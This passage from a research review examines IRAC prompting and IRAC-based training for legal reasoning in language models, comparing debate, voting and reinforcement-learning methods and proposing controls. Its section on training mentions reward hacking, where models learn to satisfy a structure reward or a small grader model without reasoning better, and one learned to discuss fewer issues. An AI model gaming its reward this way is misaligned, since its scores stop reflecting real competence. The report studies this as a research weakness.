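| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 82.7 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

IRAC changed accuracy by at most about one point. Debate raised accuracy much more for two of the models but lowered it for Llama, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weak models reinforce each other's mistakes. Longer debates also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

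Debate uses far more computation than a single IRAC answer, because three copies of the model each respond in three rounds, producing nine responses before they vote. A majority vote over three separate answers scored at most 1.4 points higher than asking the plain question, but a vote over nine answers would be a fairer comparison with debate.

### Training on IRAC traces

Training can teach a model to use the IRAC structure, so that the structure doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt. *Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought*, a paper on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a training method called IRAC-R1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first learns to imitate IRAC traces from a stronger model, then reinforcement learning rewards it for keeping to the structure. The model's accuracy on bar exam questions rose from 47.9% to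 58.1%, and to 61.5% when the prompt included the right legal passage.

This ten-point gain is much larger than most gains from IRAC prompts. But the model can learn law as well as structure from the stronger model's traces. The paper's abstract attributes the gain to IRAC rather than generic step-by-step reasoning, but gives no figures for that comparison. A convincing control would train a second copy of the model on ordinary reasoning traces from the same teacher, for the same questions and of about the same length. Both copies would then get the same amount of reinforcement learning, but only the copy trained on IRAC traces would be rewarded for structure.

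The abstract also describes retrieval, not reasoning, as the apparent main bottleneck when a model has to look up the law. But the right passage added only 3.4 points, and the trained model still got 38.5% of the questions wrong even with that passage. Much of the remaining difficulty must lie in using the passage or in law it doesn't contain.

A model can earn a reward for structure without reasoning better. *JPO* (2026), which trains models to predict criminal judgments, acknowledges that learning the format doesn't guarantee legally grounded reasoning. Its second stage therefore rewards correct predictions and consistency between steps as well as complete structure. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to score the reasoning, with an emphasis on syllogistic form. A model trained this way may learn what the small scoring model accepts as a syllogism. SyLeR's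 reward had a related weakness, since it didn't check whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The model trained on LEGIT scores learned to discuss fewer issues.

### Why the gains may not carry over

Developers use reinforcement learning to train current reasoning models to write an internal chain of thought before they answer (*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, 2026). If an IRAC prompt helped GPT-3.5 mainly by making it write out intermediate steps, a reasoning model should gain little from the same prompt. It could do worse, as most reasoning models did with MSLR's expert chain.

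Strong models also have less room to improve. Qwen3-32B already got 89% of the COLIEE questions right without IRAC. A structure might still help a leading model notice an issue or check an exception in harder work, such as the research assignments in LegalReasonBench, but results from short questions that supply the rule can't establish that.

### Controls for the three explanations

An experiment on the Sunday deadline and similar problems could separate the explanations by comparing several versions of the same task.

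| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Compare IRAC with equally long reasoning under neutral headings, and have graders mark only the final answer in a standard form. | IRAC still does better, and the model overlooks the Sunday less often. |
| More text before the answer | Use the same neutral headings, and also ask for the verdict before the IRAC analysis. | Neutral headings work as well as IRAC, and the gain disappears when the verdict comes first. |
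| A format that suits the grader | Convert the same answers to a common format before grading, and count unreadable answers separately. | The gain disappears although the verdicts and reasons are unchanged. |

Any comparison of length has to include a reasoning model's internal reasoning, because a short visible answer may follow thousands of hidden words. Putting the verdict first in the visible answer also wouldn't work as a control, since the model may have already reached its verdict during the hidden reasoning.

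The researchers should try as many wordings of the neutral prompt as of the IRAC prompt, choose the best of each on practice questions, and run both several times on new questions. They could also include the version in which the company files on Tuesday. A prompt that only made the model more inclined to answer "on time" would raise its score on the Monday version and lower it on the Tuesday one.
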